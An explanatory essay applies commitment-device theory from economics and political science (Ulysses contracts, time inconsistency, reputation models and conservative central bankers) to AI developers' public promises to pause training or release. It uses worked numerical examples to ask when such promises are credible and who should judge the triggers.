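# Commitment devices from economics and political science, applied to AI companies' promises to pause

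## What a pause promise is and what it means to bind oneself

A pause promise is a public statement by an AI developer that it will stop or delay the training, internal use or release of a model under stated conditions. Several of the largest developers have made one since 2023. Such a promise is easy to make but may be hard to keep once a finished model is ready for customers and rivals have not stopped. Economists and political scientists have long studied how a person, a government or a firm can bind itself to a decision that it will later be tempted to abandon. They call the methods commitment devices, which are arrangements made in advance that remove a later option, make it less attractive, or give the later decision to someone else. Some of these devices have worked and others have failed, and the reasons why can help readers judge how much an AI developer's promise to pause is worth.

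### Developers, safety frameworks and triggers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task rather than one. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Training is the long and expensive computation in which a model learns from data, and it produces a set of numbers called the weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model and remove the safety training that the developer added. Release comes after training, when the company lets outsiders use the model, though its own staff may have used it for some time before then.

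A safety framework is a document describing how a developer will test, monitor and control its most advanced models. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve published or updated theirs in 2025. Most of the frameworks cover cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The frameworks are built around conditional promises that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguards Y in place. The "if" part is the trigger, usually a capability that the developer looks for with tests called evaluations.

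*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through an example. (Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic.) The trigger is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education but no specialist knowledge, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend and, with the model's help, a better than one in ten chance of success. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Until it can meet these conditions, it must not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development at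 the first warning signs, since the available tests only approximate the danger and a prudent company would leave a margin.

Anthropic made a promise of this form in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It said that if a system showed certain dangerous capabilities, it would neither deploy that system nor train more powerful ones until certain safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes a "commitment to pause the scaling", where scaling means making models broadly more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. Elsewhere Anthropic used softer wording, writing that the policy "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic had not yet written the safeguards for its fourth and higher safety levels, and undertook only to write those for the fourth before its models reached the third.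 It would therefore set some of the conditions for ending its own pause later. Anthropic withdrew the pause promise with version 3.0 of the policy, which Longterm Wiki dates to 24 February 2026.

Developers promise to stop different things. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model that reached its "Critical" level until safeguards met a matching standard. Meta would withhold a high-risk model from release and stop developing a critical one. Amazon promised only to keep a model from the public until it had suitable protections, and Microsoft promised further review and mitigation. Delaying a launch is a very different sacrifice from abandoning a training run, and people who speak of "pausing" often don't say which they mean.

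### Plans, promises and commitments

AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety, urges them to explain what they plan to do in various situations and to distinguish these plans from binding commitments. This is harder than it sounds, because AI companies call nearly everything they announce a "commitment."

A plan is a statement of what a company expects to do, such as "We expect to delay the launch if the tests go badly." The company can change it without wronging anyone. A promise, such as "We will not launch until the safeguards work," invites other people to rely on it, so a company that breaks it wrongs them and may damage its reputation. A commitment, in the economic sense, changes the situation the company will face later. A company that promises not to launch also makes a commitment if it gives an outside body the legal power to block the launch.

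The strict version of this idea comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. As the philosopher Bruno Verbeek restates it, an agent commits herself when she does something that removes some of her later options and adds none. A bare pause promise fails this test because every training run open to the company the day before the announcement is still open the day after.

*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) uses a looser standard, under which a device only has to attach a penalty to an option. Devices range from hard, where the penalty is so high that the option is effectively gone, to soft, where the only penalty is psychological. A savings account that forfeits interest when the holder misses a monthly payment is fairly hard, while an ordinary account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft. A public pause promise counts for something on this scale, but how much depends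 on what customers, employees and legislators would do to a company that broke it. Without some punishment from them, the promise is about as soft as the vacation account.

### Ulysses at the mast

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the title essay of Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), a study of what he called precommitment or self-binding. In book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the crew must first tie him to the mast, and if he begs them to untie him, they must add more rope. Ulysses gives the crew these instructions before they reach the Sirens. When he hears the song, he signals for release, but the crew tighten the ropes and keep rowing. They untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

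The scheme has four parts. Ulysses knew about the temptation in advance, and roughly where it would begin. He had a means of restraint that he could not undo alone. The crew could not hear the song, so they had no wish to turn toward the island, and he had already told them how to treat his pleas. Finally, they could tell when the restraint should end without asking him.

An AI developer meets some of these conditions. It can foresee the temptation, and a framework with a trigger is an attempt to say beforehand where the danger starts. It is harder to find people who can do what Ulysses's crew did and hold the company to its promise, because directors and employees who own shares face the same temptation as the chief executive. The end of a pause is also harder to reach. Ulysses only had to get out of earshot, whereas a pause lasts until the safeguards exist, and some of those may depend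 on research that nobody has yet done.

Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, raises a further difficulty with the story by asking his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The man at the mast is their captain, and his order to untie him is more recent than his order to keep him tied.

Bryan and colleagues give the same puzzle a simple formal shape. A runner sets out on a ten-mile session having signed a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. Let *B* be the true benefit of running and *C* the true cost, both in dollars. Before the start she believes that the benefit is greater (*B*₀ > *C*₀). On the road she will believe the opposite (*B*₁ < *C*₁), so without the contract she would walk. With it, she runs if

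*B*₁ + 1000 > *C*₁,

which is to say, if the penalty is larger than the gap between cost and benefit as she sees them when tired. The contract can therefore fail her in two ways. If the penalty is smaller than the gap, she walks anyway and loses the money. If her first judgement was wrong and *C* really is greater than *B*, the contract may push her through a run that she would have been right to give up. Bryan and colleagues think this second failure gets too little attention, since the tired runner may well have the better information about what running costs. Her choices alone do not reveal which of her two judgements was correct.

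Ulysses could trust his earlier judgement because a goddess had told him it was sound. A developer has no such assurance, and when it reaches a trigger it will know things it did not know when it wrote the promise, such as how the model behaves, what the safeguards can do and how close the competition is. Karnofsky concedes that today's evaluations and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and that testers will probably never be able to rule out entirely that a model has a dangerous capability. A company that revises its promise may have learned something, or it may have given in to the temptation the promise was meant to guard against. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which, and this is the main argument both against binding a developer very tightly and for letting somebody else judge the revision.

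### Three kinds of device

Some devices remove the option. A person who takes only a fixed amount of cash to a party cannot spend more than that before going home. Others leave the option open but attach a penalty to it, as the runner's contract does. With the remaining kind, a person hands the decision to someone else. For example, a guest gives a friend her car keys at the start of the evening and tells him to keep them if she has been drinking, whatever she says later. This is a Ulysses contract, an agreement in which a person instructs others to overrule her later wishes in a stated situation.

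Real arrangements often combine these kinds of commitment. The ropes kept Ulysses from steering for the island, but they would have been useless if the crew had still been taking his orders. It is difficult for an AI company to fully remove its own option to continue. Some safety frameworks provide for deleting a model's weights, but a company that keeps its data, chips and staff can train a similar model again. Its promise therefore has to rely mostly on penalties and outside decision-makers, and both depend on people other than the promiser being willing to act when needed.

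### Two reasons for binding oneself

Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, separates the devices people use from the reasons they have for using them. People may bind themselves against their own anger, he observes, and they may also bind themselves *to* anger in order to get their way. In the first case a person fears what he will later want. In the second he wants to change what somebody else does, like the driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. (Elster had also come to doubt that constitutions are mainly self-binding, since those who write them so often bind other people.)

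Bryan and colleagues' definition of a commitment device excludes strategic arrangements, which are meant to influence other people. By their account, a season ticket to the opera is a commitment device if the buyer wants to become more cultured, but not if she wants to keep her husband away from a football game. This limit is sensible for a review of self-control, but it would exclude much of what AI developers do. The broader sense of the term covers both attempts to control oneself and attempts to influence others.

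A pause promise serves both purposes. The developer has reason to fear its own later preferences, because the pressure to release a model will be strongest when the model is most capable and valuable. Karnofsky himself does not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run. The promise is also addressed to other people. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would like every frontier developer to adopt a similar policy, and Karnofsky hopes that early promises will serve as prototypes for regulation and start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safeguards. Employees learn from the promise what they need to build and by when, and investors learn that revenue may arrive late.

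The two motives call for different commitments. A promise aimed at rivals or regulators achieves much of its purpose once they believe it, whether or not it would hold under pressure, so a company with only that motive will want a visible promise that burdens it little. A company that distrusts its later self needs a restraint that works even when nobody is praising the company. Outsiders see the same published document in either case.

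Competitors make the problem worse. A developer that pauses while others carry on loses customers and perhaps its lead, and the danger it meant to prevent may still arrive in a rival's model. Karnofsky proposes an escape clause, which lets the promiser depart from the rule in stated circumstances. In his version, a developer may stop keeping its promise if someone who has not adopted such rules is close to building a more capable model. AI Lab Watch instead suggests that the company promise to act once it has assurance that all other frontier developers will do the same, and say how they could give that assurance. Both approaches make the promise easier to make, but somebody has to judge whether the rival is close or the assurance is good enough. If the company itself is the judge, it regains much of the freedom it gave up.

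### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

An economist can use a formal model to work out exactly when a promise is worth keeping, given assumptions about what the promiser wants and knows, but the model cannot establish whether a particular board of directors fits those assumptions. Experiments provide stronger evidence about cause and effect, because researchers can offer a commitment contract to some people at random and withhold it from others. However, the subjects are mostly individuals, and the sums at stake are tiny compared with the revenue from a frontier model.

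Comparisons across countries cover real institutions and large stakes, but they make cause and effect harder to infer. A public that hates inflation may both demand an independent central bank and keep prices steady by other means, so a researcher may credit the statute with an effect of public opinion. Case histories, such as those of currency pegs, let a historian follow events up to the day a government abandoned its commitment. But there are few of them, and a dramatic collapse attracts more study than a rule that held for decades without incident.

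The AI developers' record is directly relevant, but it is short, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks, and no standard outside audit. A developer that has never paused may have broken its promise or may never have reached the trigger for a pause, and an observer without access to the test results often cannot tell which.

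## Theory: why a sincere promise stops being worth keeping

A company that breaks a pause promise may have been sincere when it made it. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce today but won't be the best one to carry out later, even if nothing unforeseen happens. The classic account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), whose simplest example concerns a government and a flood plain.

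### Houses on a flood plain

The government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, because the dams and levees to protect them are expensive. It could announce that it will never build such defenses. If people believed this, they would live somewhere else, and the government would spend nothing. But once the houses are there, protecting them is better than letting them flood. Everyone can foresee this, so, as Kydland and Prescott remark, people build on the plain unless a law forbids it, and army engineers later put up the levees.

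A stern announcement can only influence people before they build their houses. By the time the government decides about the levees, the houses exist, and the government has nothing more to gain from sounding stern. Choosing the best action each time, without a binding rule, is called discretion. Here it leads to a worse result than a promise the government could not break.

Kydland and Prescott show exactly what discretion leaves out. Let *S* be the public's welfare, *p* the government's later policy, *x*₁ what people do before the government acts, and *x*₂ what they do afterwards. A government with discretion chooses *p* when *x*₁ is already in the past. A government that could bind itself beforehand would also take account of

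(∂*x*₁/∂*p*) × (∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ × ∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁).

The first factor is how much people's early decisions respond to the policy they expect. The second is how much those decisions affect welfare, both directly and through people's later decisions. If either factor is zero, discretion does as well as a binding promise.

Patents pose the same problem. Once something has been invented, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but people would invent less if they expected the government to do this. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for the pair's Nobel prize, gives a starker example. A tax on savings cannot discourage saving that people have already done, so a government free to revise its tax policy will tax the whole return on savings before it taxes wages. People expect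 this and save nothing, so the government has to raise all its money from wages.

None of these governments is greedy or foolish. Kydland and Prescott write that policymakers should not have discretion even though they are not "stupid or evil." Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result holds even in a society where all households are identical and nobody's interests conflict. So replacing an AI company's directors with better people would not necessarily make its pause promise credible.

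### The inflation example, step by step

The best-known application is to inflation. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) uses an example from Kydland and Prescott to explain why governments that dislike inflation produce so much of it. The logic is the same in a simplified version that replaces the paper's unemployment rate with output.

Employers and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire more people and output rises above its normal level. Inflation that everyone expected has no such effect. The government wants no inflation, but it also wants output above normal, because taxes and similar distortions hold production down. Its loss is

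*L* = ½[π² + *w*(*y* − *k*)²], where *y* = π − πᵉ.

Here π is actual inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation, both in percent. *y* is output above normal, *k* is the government's target for *y*, and *w* is the weight the government puts on output. Squaring the terms makes a large miss much worse than a small one. Let *w* = 0.5 and *k* = 4.

Suppose first that the government promises zero inflation, people believe it, and it keeps its word. Inflation matches expectations, so output stays at its normal level, four points below the target. The loss is ½[0 + 0.5 × 16] = 4.

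If people believe the promise and the government breaks it, raising inflation slightly adds π to the loss per unit of inflation, while the extra output subtracts 0.5 × (4 − π). The government chooses π = 1.33, where the two are equal. Output is then also 1.33 above normal, and the loss is ½[1.78 + 0.5 × 7.11] = 2.67. This loss is smaller than if the government had kept its promise. The public is better off too, since Barro and Gordon assume that the government shares the public's preferences.

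The public can do this calculation too, so it won't expect zero. If it expects 1.33%, the government's best choice rises to 1.78%, which is again higher than expected. The government chooses exactly what people expect only when they expect 2%, because inflation is then painful enough that a further surprise isn't worth it. The loss is ½[4 + 0.5 × 16] = 6.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
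|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed promise, broken | 0% | 1.33% | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Believed promise, kept | 0% | 0% | 0 | 4 |
| Discretion | 2% | 2% | 0 | 6 |

Under discretion the government gets 2% inflation and no extra output in return. In general, inflation under discretion equals *w* × *k*, so a government that cares more about output gets more inflation and still no more output. (This is why some economists recommend appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.)

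### When reputation is enough

A government sets monetary policy repeatedly, and people remember what it did. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) asked whether fear of losing trust could substitute for a binding rule. In their model, the public trusts the government as long as it did what people expected in the previous period. After a breach, people expect the discretionary inflation rate for one period and then trust the government again.

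With the numbers above, a government that breaks its promise gains 4 − 2.67 = 1.33 today and loses 6 − 4 = 2 next period. If it values next period at a fraction *d* of today, it keeps the promise when 2*d* is at least 1.33, so *d* must be at least two-thirds. A longer punishment deters more. If trust never came back, *d* would only have to be at least 0.4.

Reputation may support a weaker promise when it cannot support the ideal one. At *d* = 0.5, with one period of punishment, nobody would believe a promise of zero inflation, but a promise of about 0.3% would hold because the government would gain less by breaking it. In Barro and Gordon's own second model, which has a slightly different loss function, zero inflation is never credible, and the best promise the government can keep lies between zero and the discretionary rate. Similarly, an AI company whose reputation is too weak to make an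 open-ended halt credible might still be believed if it promised to delay a launch by two months.

Reputation fails if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last period there is no future trust to lose, so the government cheats, and the public expects it to. Since trust in the last period is lost whatever the government does, it has no reason to keep its promise in the period before either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. An end that is merely possible does less damage, since it has the same effect as a lower *d*. Reputation can also fail in a single period when the temptation to cheat is unusually large, as in a war, when a government badly needs the revenue that surprise inflation brings.

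These weaknesses matter a good deal for pause promises. A developer would be close to a final round if it expected one model to settle the competition for good, or if it were about to run out of money. The trigger is also likely to fire when the temptation to break the promise is unusually large. The public sees inflation figures every month, but a trigger may fire once in several years or never, so a developer has few chances to show that it keeps its word when doing so requires a sacrifice.

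### Changing tastes

In all these examples the government's preferences stay the same, but a person may also abandon a plan because his preferences shift as the time to carry it out approaches. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) studied someone who spreads his spending over time and can reconsider later. He found that this person sticks to his plan only if he discounts the future at a constant rate. Otherwise he will keep revising it, even if his income and desires turn out as he expected. If he foresees this, he can bind himself or settle for a plan that he will actually follow.

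Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) uses a simple form of such preferences, in which everything later than today receives an extra discount. Suppose this discount multiplies later effort and benefits by 0.6, and a task takes 7 units of effort next month and brings 10 units of benefit the month after. Today the task looks worth 0.6 × (10 − 7) = 1.8, so the person plans to do it. Next month the effort is immediate and only the benefit is discounted, so the task is worth 0.6 × 10 − 7 = −1, and the person puts it off. A management team might behave like this about a launch date. But even a perfectly patient team could face Kydland and Prescott's problem, which calls for a different remedy because more self-control would not help the government in their flood plain example.

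### A pause promise with numbers

A hypothetical developer would gain 10 from being believed when it promises to pause. The trigger for the pause has a 50% chance of firing. If it fires, the developer would lose 15 by pausing, or 5 in embarrassment and lost trust by breaking its promise. Making the promise and keeping it has an expected value of 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5, so a developer that could bind itself would make the promise.

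When the trigger fires, the company has already received the 10 and will keep it whatever it does. It would lose 15 by pausing and 5 by carrying on, so it carries on. A foresighted audience expects this and gives the company nothing for the promise. A company that promises anyway faces an expected loss of 2.5, since it gets no credit and may still be penalized for the breach. It does better to say nothing, so a developer's silence about pausing need not mean that it cares less about danger than its rivals do.

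The problem is worse when the audience is credulous, because the company then collects 10, breaks the promise if the trigger fires, and gains 7.5 on average, three times what it would earn by keeping the promise. People who praise pause promises without asking what would make companies keep them are rewarding the companies most willing to break them.

The remedy is a device that raises the cost of breaking the promise above 15. The company would then pause, the audience could rely on the promise, and the promise would be worth 2.5 again. If the device works, the company never pays the penalty. But the penalty has to exceed the cost of pausing when the time comes, which nobody knows in advance. If a pause were equally likely to cost 10 or 20, a penalty of 16 would make the company keep its promise only half the time.

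Enforceable penalties are also hard to arrange. Laibson notes that American courts generally let a contract specify compensation for the other party's likely losses, but refuse to enforce a sum meant purely as a deterrent. If a developer agreed to pay a charity a billion dollars for failing to pause, a court might well refuse to make the developer pay, because the charity would have lost nothing by the breach. The runner who promised a friend $1,000 has the same problem. Her later self can also ask the friend to cancel the contract, and Laibson gives such renegotiation as another reason these arrangements fail.

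### Who gives the developer something in advance?

The example depends on the 10. In Kydland and Prescott's formula, the problem disappears if nobody's early decision depends on the later policy, so the analogy holds only if somebody does something for the developer because they expect it to pause.

A promise to pause may benefit an AI developer in several ways. A safety researcher may choose to work there because of the promise. Legislators may put off a law because companies appear to be restraining themselves. A cautious customer may build its products on the developer's models, or a rival may adopt a similar policy. It is hard to say how much these benefits are worth, and a developer might well receive most of them because of its general reputation, whatever commitments to pause its framework contains.

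It also matters whether people can take back what they gave the company. A house on a flood plain stays where it is, but a researcher can resign and a legislature can pass the law it postponed. If they would do so promptly after a breach, the company still has something to lose when the trigger is met, and the 10 is partly a rent it earns by continuing to keep its promise. The flood-plain analogy fits best when people can't take back what they gave, as when a legislature misses its one good chance to regulate.

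The inflation model also assumes that the government wants what the public wants, and that a surprise benefits both. An AI company, by contrast, may care less about a danger to strangers than the strangers do. It could then break its promise out of self-interest, which would not be a paradox. The 2.5 in the example is only the promise's value to the company and excludes any harm a pause would spare everyone else. A promise that is not worth making for the company may therefore be well worth having for the public, which is an argument for a legal requirement.

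### Temptation and new information

A promise can be broken for reasons other than time inconsistency. The Royal Swedish Academy stresses that Kydland and Prescott's result does not come from policymakers reacting to unforeseen shocks, and Strotz's consumer abandons his plan though he has learned nothing new. Suppose, by contrast, that a developer promises to pause if a model passes a certain test of weapons knowledge, then discovers that the test measures little more than what is in a textbook. Halting a training run because a model passed that test would be foolish, and replacing the test would repair a badly designed promise.

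One way to tell whether a company has learned something or is giving in to temptation is to ask whether it would have written the new rule at the start, had it known then what it knows now. This is hard to answer because a company may be doing both at once. A company examines its trigger most closely when the trigger is about to fire, so it will tend to find the real flaws in its promise just when it most wants to find some. This makes Anthropic's 2026 withdrawal of its pause promise, which Karnofsky has defended, hard to judge from outside.

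Barro and Gordon saw the same difficulty in monetary policy. Policymakers have a motive to blame inflation on something else when the public cannot easily check what they did. They also want to announce that a bad regime is over so that the public will trust them again. An AI company could use a new version of its safety framework for either purpose. Outsiders who punish every revision will sometimes punish a company for being honest about a mistake, but if they excuse them all, the promise will not deter anything.

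Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and suggested that changes to the rules might take effect only after two years. Such a delay removes most of the temptation, because a company can't rewrite the conditions for a pause in the week they are met. But the Academy notes that a simple rule that can't respond to unforeseen events may do worse than discretion. Karnofsky thought today's evaluations might look ill-conceived in about two years, which is as long as the proposed delay.

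A company can benefit from having an outsider judge its revisions to a promise. Suppose one trigger in five is a false alarm, and a device already deters the company from breaking the promise openly. If the company must pause for every trigger, the promise is worth 2.5 to it, as before. If a reliable judge excuses it from pausing for false alarms, the company pauses only 40% of the time and the promise is worth 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 4. If the company is its own judge, it will be tempted to call every alarm false, and an audience that foresees this will again give it nothing.

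## Theory: giving the decision to someone more cautious

A developer would benefit from a reliable judge of whether its triggers for a pause have been met, but it would have to find one and then not interfere. Governments face the same difficulty with inflation, and many of them hand monetary policy to a central bank. Economists who studied this arrangement concluded that a government should appoint someone cautious, who gives more weight to the feared harm, in this case inflation, than the government does. They also concluded that the appointee can be too cautious, and they still disagree about whether the appointment solves the problem at all.

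### The conservative central banker

In the inflation example, discretion led to 2% inflation, which was the government's weight on output times its target. A banker who puts less weight on output therefore produces less inflation, and one who puts no weight on it produces none.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed why a government should nevertheless not appoint such a person. Economies suffer shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, after employers and workers have agreed on wages. A banker can soften a bad shock by allowing some extra inflation. To include this in the example, let output be

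*y* = π − πᵉ + ε,

where ε is a shock that averages zero and has a variance of 9, so that a typical shock is about three points. The banker sees the shock before he acts. Call his weight on output *b*, and keep 0.5 as society's weight. Society's expected loss is then

4 + 8*b*² + 4.5(0.5 + *b*²)/(1 + *b*)².

The first term, 4, is the loss from average output falling short of the target, which no banker can eliminate. The second term is the loss from average inflation, and the third is the loss from shocks.

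| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as society) | 2% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 7.50 |
| 0.14 | 0.56% | 0.16 | 1.80 | 5.96 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 2.25 | 6.25 |

When a shock would lower output by three points, the banker who shares society's weight raises inflation by one point, so output falls by only two. The banker with a weight of zero does nothing, and output falls by three.

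The best banker lies between these two because a small move away from either extreme reduces one loss much more than it increases the other. Lowering the weight on output from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the loss from average inflation by 0.72 and adds only about 0.02 to the loss from shocks, since the first banker was already handling shocks exactly as society wanted. Raising the weight from zero to 0.05 adds 0.02 to the loss from average inflation and cuts the loss from shocks by 0.20. The total loss is lowest at a weight of about 0.14. That banker cares about seven times as much about inflation as about output, whereas society cares twice as much. Rogoff calls the ideal weight on inflation "large, but finite." If shocks were larger, the best banker would be closer to society's view, and if there were none, the banker who ignores output would be best.

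Rogoff's later essay, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, describes how Congress would see the arrangement. Once wages are set, Congress sincerely wishes the central banker would inflate more and complains that his interest rates are too high. It reappoints him anyway, because the public will expect low inflation next year only if he is still in charge. But in a war, a banker who cares only about inflation could do serious damage by refusing to inflate.

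### Paying by results, or overruling at a price

Rogoff's banker reduces average inflation but responds badly to shocks. *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh 1995) shows how to avoid this in a simple one-period model by tying the banker's reward to actual inflation. In the example, the government would appoint someone who shares its own weight of 0.5 and charge him 2 for each percentage point of inflation. The charge exactly cancels his temptation to push output above normal, so average inflation is zero, and he still responds to shocks as society would like. The expected loss falls to 5.5, the same as under a perfect binding rule.

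A lower inflation target can have the same effect as a fine. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed that the government can get the inflation rate it wants by setting the banker's target below that rate by exactly the expected excess. In the example, it would tell him to aim for −2%, and inflation would average zero. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, found that Rogoff's banker can still be the best choice, even when such fines and targets are available, if wage-setters learn something about the shock before they sign. The temptation to inflate then varies from year to year, and a fixed fine or target may not remove all of it.

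*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) kept the conservative banker but let the government overrule him at a penalty. If the banker has a weight of 0.14, expected inflation is 0.56%, and the penalty is 3, the government leaves him alone when there is no shock, because overruling him would gain it only 0.69. The gain passes 3 when a shock would lower output by about five points, which happens roughly one period in twenty if shocks follow a normal distribution.

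The banker can do this calculation too. Suppose output is about to fall by eight points. On his own he would set inflation at 1.5%, while the government would want 4.2%. He sets it at about 2.2%, just high enough that the government wouldn't gain by overriding him. The threat therefore changes his decision in an emergency without being carried out, and he remains strict the rest of the time. If the penalty for an override were below 0.69, however, the government would want to override him even in a period with no shock. The public would anticipate this and stop expecting low inflation.

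### Who sets the goal and who chooses the means

*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of central bank independence that people often confuse. A bank with goal independence decides what monetary policy is for, and could decide, for example, that steady output matters more than steady prices. A bank with instrument independence only chooses how to reach a goal that someone else has set. The paper's example of instrument independence is the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, whose contract with the government specified its goals but let it choose its methods.

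They favored letting the central bank choose its instruments but not its goals, because fighting inflation can deepen a recession, and they did not want a bank isolated from politics to decide how deep a recession the public should bear. Fischer (1995), in *The Unending Search for Monetary Salvation*, added that a bank should face definite consequences if it misses its goal. He preferred that the bank answer to elected officials, partly because central bankers "tend to lead sheltered lives" and might otherwise become too conservative.

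Debelle and Fischer wrote that Rogoff's banker has no goal independence, because the government picks him for his goals, but a year later Fischer wrote that he does have goal independence. Even a banker picked for his views may behave differently once in office, as Supreme Court justices sometimes do. A written goal at least lets outsiders see when he has departed from it.

### Does delegation only move the problem?

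McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that a contract between a government and its central bank does not remove the temptation to break a promise. In his words, such contracts "merely relocate it." A government that would have inflated can instead waive the banker's fine after the public has signed its wage agreements. (McCallum also doubted that a central bank without a binding rule must give in to the temptation in the first place.)

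Jensen (1997) modeled this objection in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*. The government announces a penalty for inflation, the public sets wages, and the government can then change the penalty before the banker acts. The government suffers a loss if it changes the penalty, and the loss grows disproportionately with the size of the change. With the numbers already in use and no shocks, if the weight on this loss is 1, the government announces a penalty of 2.3 per point, later softens it to 1.4, and gets inflation of 0.6%. If the weight is 4, inflation is 0.2%. Inflation reaches zero only if the loss from changing the banker's terms outweighs everything else the government cares about.

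More surprisingly, he finds that appointing a banker can make a government that also relies on its reputation more willing to break its promise. Without a banker, the government in the example keeps its promise of zero inflation if it values next period at least two-thirds as much as today. With a banker and a cost weight of 1, it has to value next period at least 0.87 times as much as today. The banker lowers what the government gains by cheating from 1.33 to 0.53, but also makes the aftermath more bearable, which reduces the punishment by a larger proportion, from 2 to 0.62. A safeguard that limits the damage from lost trust can therefore weaken a government's reason to keep its promise.

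Defenders of delegation reply that dismissing a banker is harder than breaking one's own word. Rotondi (2000), in a paper also called *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, collects several versions of this reply. Persson and Tabellini argued that dismissal only has to be hard while existing wage contracts last, because a surprise is useless once people have had time to renegotiate. Rotondi argued that dismissal can be far from prohibitively difficult if the banker is building his own reputation, since the public may go on believing the banker when it would not believe the government.

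Making the banker's terms public is a more disputed remedy. Some economists found that delegation helps if the public can observe those terms, even when it cannot fully monitor what the banker does. Jensen replied that they had only assumed the terms were visible. Obstfeld and Rogoff raised the related worry that a government might secretly compensate the banker for whatever he loses by inflating.

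Rogoff took seriously the claim that a central bank is a "mere veil" which the government will overrule whenever they truly disagree. He answered that revoking a bank's charter takes time, with committee hearings and debates, and that even a short delay is useful if surprise inflation has only short-lived effects. But he saw that the delay depends on disagreement among legislators. Surprise inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors, so somebody in the legislature wants to use every available means of stalling. A slow procedure therefore protects the banker only if some of the people with a right to slow things down are on his side.

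### What "more cautious" means for a halt decision

A halt decision is the decision to stop, or to keep stopped, a training run, an internal deployment or a release. Whoever makes it has to compare the cost of stopping with a small chance of an enormous loss. If stopping costs *C*, the chance of catastrophe is *p*, and he puts the harm at *H*, he should stop when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

A cautious agent puts more weight on the harm (a larger *H*), so he stops sooner than others would at the same cost and the same estimate of the danger. A pessimist has a higher estimate of the danger (a larger *p*). Better tests can correct a pessimist's estimate, but they will not make a cautious agent care less about the harm.

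The hypothetical developer from the previous section can illustrate how cautious a decision-maker a company should want. It gains 10 if people believe its promise to pause, loses 15 if it pauses, and faces the trigger half the time. Suppose it would also lose 300 in a catastrophe, and that an investigation after each trigger reveals how likely one is. The chance turns out to be 0.1% in one case out of five, 2% in three, and 10% in one. The company gains the 10 only if people expect a pause whenever the chance is 2% or more.

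| Who decides | Halts when the danger is | Does the audience believe the promise? | Expected value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who puts the harm at 300, as the company does | 10% | No | −3.33 |
| A cautious agent who puts it at 1,500 | 2% or 10% | Yes | 3.97 |
| Someone who accepts no risk | 0.1%, 2% or 10% | Yes | 2.50 |

As with the banker, the best agent is more cautious than the company, but not infinitely cautious. The exact degree doesn't matter much here, because anyone who puts the harm between 750 and 15,000 would make the same decisions as the agent in the second row. The company loses about 1.5 more with the agent who accepts no risk, all of it from false alarms. If half of all triggers were false alarms and the other half were divided between the two real dangers, it would lose about 3.7 more with that agent.

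Whether an alarm is false depends on who would suffer the harm. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, the company expects to lose 0.3 by continuing and 15 by pausing, so it regards the pause as a waste. If everyone else would lose 20,000 in a catastrophe, they expect to lose 20 if the company continues, and would want it to stop. An agent with the right amount of caution for shareholders may therefore be much too relaxed for the public, so it matters who chooses him.

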